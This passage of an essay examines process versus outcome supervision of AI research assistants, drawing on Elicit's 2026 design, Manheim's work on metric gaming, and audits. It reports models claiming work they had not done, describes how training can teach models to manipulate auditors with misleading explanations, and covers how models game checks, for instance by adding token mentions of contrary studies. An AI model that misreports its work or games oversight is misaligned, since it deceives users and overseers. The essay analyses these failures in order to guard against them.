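Missing steps are a particular problem for research. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained only to judge final results also became better at finding the first wrong step in a piece of work. The gains on agent tasks were 2.5 to 5.4 points, smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. The paper attributes this to the way an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step, for example by gathering too little evidence. A report on microplastics fails this way if the assistant never runs the search that would have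 found a contrary study.

### Elicit's design in 2026

In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Elicit's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, explained how they now apply Ought's idea. A research agent writes a program in a restricted language that Elicit designed. The program might have other agents screen every paper on a list and then extract data from each. Elicit's software runs the program as written, so the 9,999th paper goes through the same step as the fifth.

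To show why this matters, Stuhlmüller described an informal test that Elicit's team had run about two days earlier. The team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity risks of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had analysed. He said the models replied that they had not analysed 100. He attributed this to training that rewards a convincing result whether or not the model did the work.

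This is an anecdote from the co-founder of a competing company. It involved one task, and he didn't say which agents made the admission, how many papers they had read or what Elicit answered. The admissions are also weak evidence, because Stuhlmüller says elsewhere in the interview that current models are easy to push around. A suspicious question might lead an agent that had done the work to say it hadn't. A log of the papers each agent opened would be more reliable.

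Elicit's design addresses this failure, but running a step on every paper doesn't ensure that the model performs it well. For example, when Lagisz and colleagues repeated an extraction with the same instructions, some of Elicit's answers changed. The design also doesn't control how the models learned. Elicit still does some fine-tuning, mainly for efficiency, but it builds on general models. According to Stuhlmüller, the makers of those models train them on outcomes.

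### Objections to supervising the process

Ought conceded the most obvious objection in its original essay, calling the history of machine learning "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Structured systems for vision and language lost to systems trained end to end, in which developers optimised all the parts together for the final result. One reader commented that the maintainers of any process-based system would face strong pressure to train it end to end too. After such training, a component labelled "assess risk of bias" might no longer assess that risk, because training would have changed it in whatever way raised the overall score.

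The lesson from history is less clear for research because end-to-end systems won on benchmarks with a reliable score, and open research questions have no such score. A company can still train end to end on users' ratings, but a higher rating wouldn't show that the tool had got better at research. The same reader suggested that process-based systems might win on cost, since many products can share one well-made component.

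Byrnes expects the loss of capability to become very large for much more advanced AI. But in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, he allows that systems of the time might lose none or even gain some, because they weren't very good at working things out for themselves. His objection is therefore weaker for current research assistants than for the future systems that mainly concern him.

A harder objection is that the reasoning a model displays may not be what produced its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning need not represent what happens inside it. Byrnes complains that the term "process-based" confuses developers' plan to reward good-looking steps with their hope that nothing else important is going on. Discussing a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, he adds that such training could teach a model to manipulate its auditors, with explanations that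 gradually turn into disinformation wherever the auditors can't check them.

Stuhlmüller proposes examining an agent's actions as well as its explanations. Software can record which documents the agent opened and which parts it read. If the agent never opened a paper's methods section, its criticism of the methods has no basis in that paper, whatever explanation it gives. Such records are harder to fake than a written account, but they don't show whether the agent understood what it read or why it considered one study more important than another.

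Another of Ought's readers doubted that people can check complex processes at all, and thought a system trained for a known outcome might be easier to predict than thousands of lines of code. A short program of standard commands partly addresses this concern because someone can read it quickly, though they would still have to check the judgements that each command produces.

### Checking work without an answer key

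Some answers are easy to check once found. If a user asks whether any paper contradicts a claim and the assistant finds one, she can read it. If the assistant finds none, the reliability of its answer depends on how good the search was. Stuhlmüller says the assistant should then show that its strategy would have found such a paper if one existed.

This can matter even with a fairly good search. Suppose three papers contradict a claim, and the search has an independent 40% chance of finding each, close to the recall that Lau and Golder measured for Elicit in 2025. The chance of missing all three is 0.6³, or about 22%. At the 95% recall that Elicit has more recently reported, it would be about 1 in 8,000. But papers that contradict a claim may use similar unusual terms, so a search that misses one may be more likely to miss the others.

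The Cognitive Revolution interview also covers questions that even a perfect search would not settle. Around 2021, Ought built a tool for viewing every step a language model had taken, and found that reading the steps in order was an inefficient way to find mistakes. Byun therefore favours separate tests of the reasoning, such as checking whether the claims are consistent and how much the conclusion changes when an assumption changes. Stuhlmüller also suggests breaking a question down in different ways to see whether they lead to the same conclusion.

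Agreement between two versions is useful, but both may depend on the same incomplete search. Checking one model's work with another has the same weakness if the models make similar mistakes. Stuhlmüller does this for about a quarter of his uses of AI and says it doubles or triples the cost of those tasks.

Elicit is also working on what it calls world models, explicit records of what the evidence implies. For a cancer treatment, the record could be a diagram of causes and effects that users can inspect and the assistant can update with each new paper. These records should make contradictions easier to find, but Stuhlmüller describes the work as ongoing research, and keeping different records consistent is still an unsolved problem.

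### Protecting a metric from gaming

Developers can also make their metrics harder to exploit. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several ways to do this, mostly for measures of people and organisations.

| Protection | How it works | Cost | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People don't know what the assessor measures | Less trust, and no clear target to work towards | People infer the measure from who gets rewarded |
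| Randomisation | Chance decides some of the measures or their weights | Seems unfair and can reduce motivation | Random weights may not reflect what matters |
| Diversification | Several measures cover different parts of the goal | More data to collect and less clarity about priorities | One trick may work on all of them |
| Measures chosen afterwards | The assessor sets some weights, or drops some measures, once the work is done | Slow feedback and an appearance of arbitrariness | The assessor can favour a preferred result |
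| A limit on rewards | Results above a set standard earn nothing extra | Little reason to improve further | People treat the limit as a target |

Some of these protections, such as secrecy, work less well on a model in training than on a person. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common even if the model has no description of the scoring rule, so hiding a measure protects it only if developers also leave it out of the reward.

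Random weights have a similar limitation. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two measures, A and B, and the developer draws new weights for each report without looking at it. Then

average reward = average weight of A × A + average weight of B × B

A model that maximises its average reward should therefore behave as if the weights were fixed at their averages. Randomness is more useful for choosing which reports to audit, because a product team can't prepare only the 20 reports a specialist will open if it doesn't know which ones they are.

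Diversification can help if the added measure covers something that the others miss. Take the earlier example of a tool that divides ten units of effort between checking and polish, and whose rating counts polish twice. If the company also measures checking and gives it a weight of k, the tool maximises

total = checking + 2 × polish + k × checking

The new measure changes nothing if k is below 1, because the tool still puts all its effort into polish, but if k is above 1 the tool puts all its effort into checking. This assumes that the company can measure checking directly. If the company instead counts the sources the tool opened, the tool could open hundreds and read none. Adding retention and preference votes to a thumbs-up rating would help even less, because none of them reflects an omission that users don't notice.

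Choosing measures after the work is done suits periodic reviews. At the end of each quarter, an outside specialist could decide which kinds of claim to check in reports the tool has already written. To limit favouritism, Manheim recommends leaving only part of the measure to be chosen afterwards, by someone who isn't directly involved. He also suggests imagining, before adopting a measure, how people could game it. This takes little effort, but he notes that organisations often do it badly.

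### Audits outside training and early stopping

An imperfect check is safer as an audit than as a reward. Stuhlmüller argues that a reward has to withstand a model that optimises hard against it, whereas an audit is useful even if it reveals only some of the mistakes. Suppose a company checks whether reports mention contrary studies. An audit would expose many one-sided reports, but a model rewarded for passing the check might learn to add one dismissive sentence about contrary studies to every report.

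To get this safety, the company has to give up expert judgements that it could have used for training. The audit can still gradually become a target if managers always release the version that scores best on it. Suppose twelve versions are equally good and the random error in each audit score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will then be about 3.3 points too high on average. The company can correct this by auditing the winner again on new questions, which adds to the cost.

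Developers can also use audits, but not the proxy, to decide when to stop training. They can save copies of the model during training, have specialists assess reports from each copy, and release the copy with the best reports. If the specialists assess only a few reports, developers may mistake a random dip for a sign that quality has peaked, and stop before the model has finished improving. Stopping early also doesn't help if training on the proxy does harm from the start, as with the tool that splits its effort evenly between checking and polish.

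### Features that show contrary evidence

Makers can also help users judge a report by showing them opposing papers, as Elicit's early "possible critiques" feature did. Such a feature requires extra searches and reading time, and it can create false balance if it puts one weak study beside twenty strong ones. It can also falsely reassure users when it finds no opposing papers.

Elicit also lets users decide what counts as good evidence. A user can exclude case studies, for example, or accept only trials with at least 1,000 participants. Byun says this is better than relying on a journal's prestige, and notes that a foundational paper on the gene-editing method CRISPR appeared in a lower-ranked journal. She acknowledges that Elicit's agent still has only a fuzzy understanding of which sources are better. User control works well for specialists, but someone who wants a particular answer can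 choose criteria that exclude studies that contradict it.

The company is considering confidence levels for individual claims, so that users can tell a settled finding from a disputed one. The levels would help only if they were stable. According to Stuhlmüller, a model that puts a clinical trial's chance of failure at 30% will often change its estimate after almost any comment from the user, whereas an expert would usually have considered the point already.

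The number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths indirectly tests the effect of showing people contrary evidence. The evidence lowered participants' confidence, which was an improvement because most of them were wrong, but it may not have helped them find the rule. A test of a feature such as "possible critiques" should therefore include questions on which users start out right and the opposing papers are weak, to see whether the feature also leads them to abandon sound conclusions.
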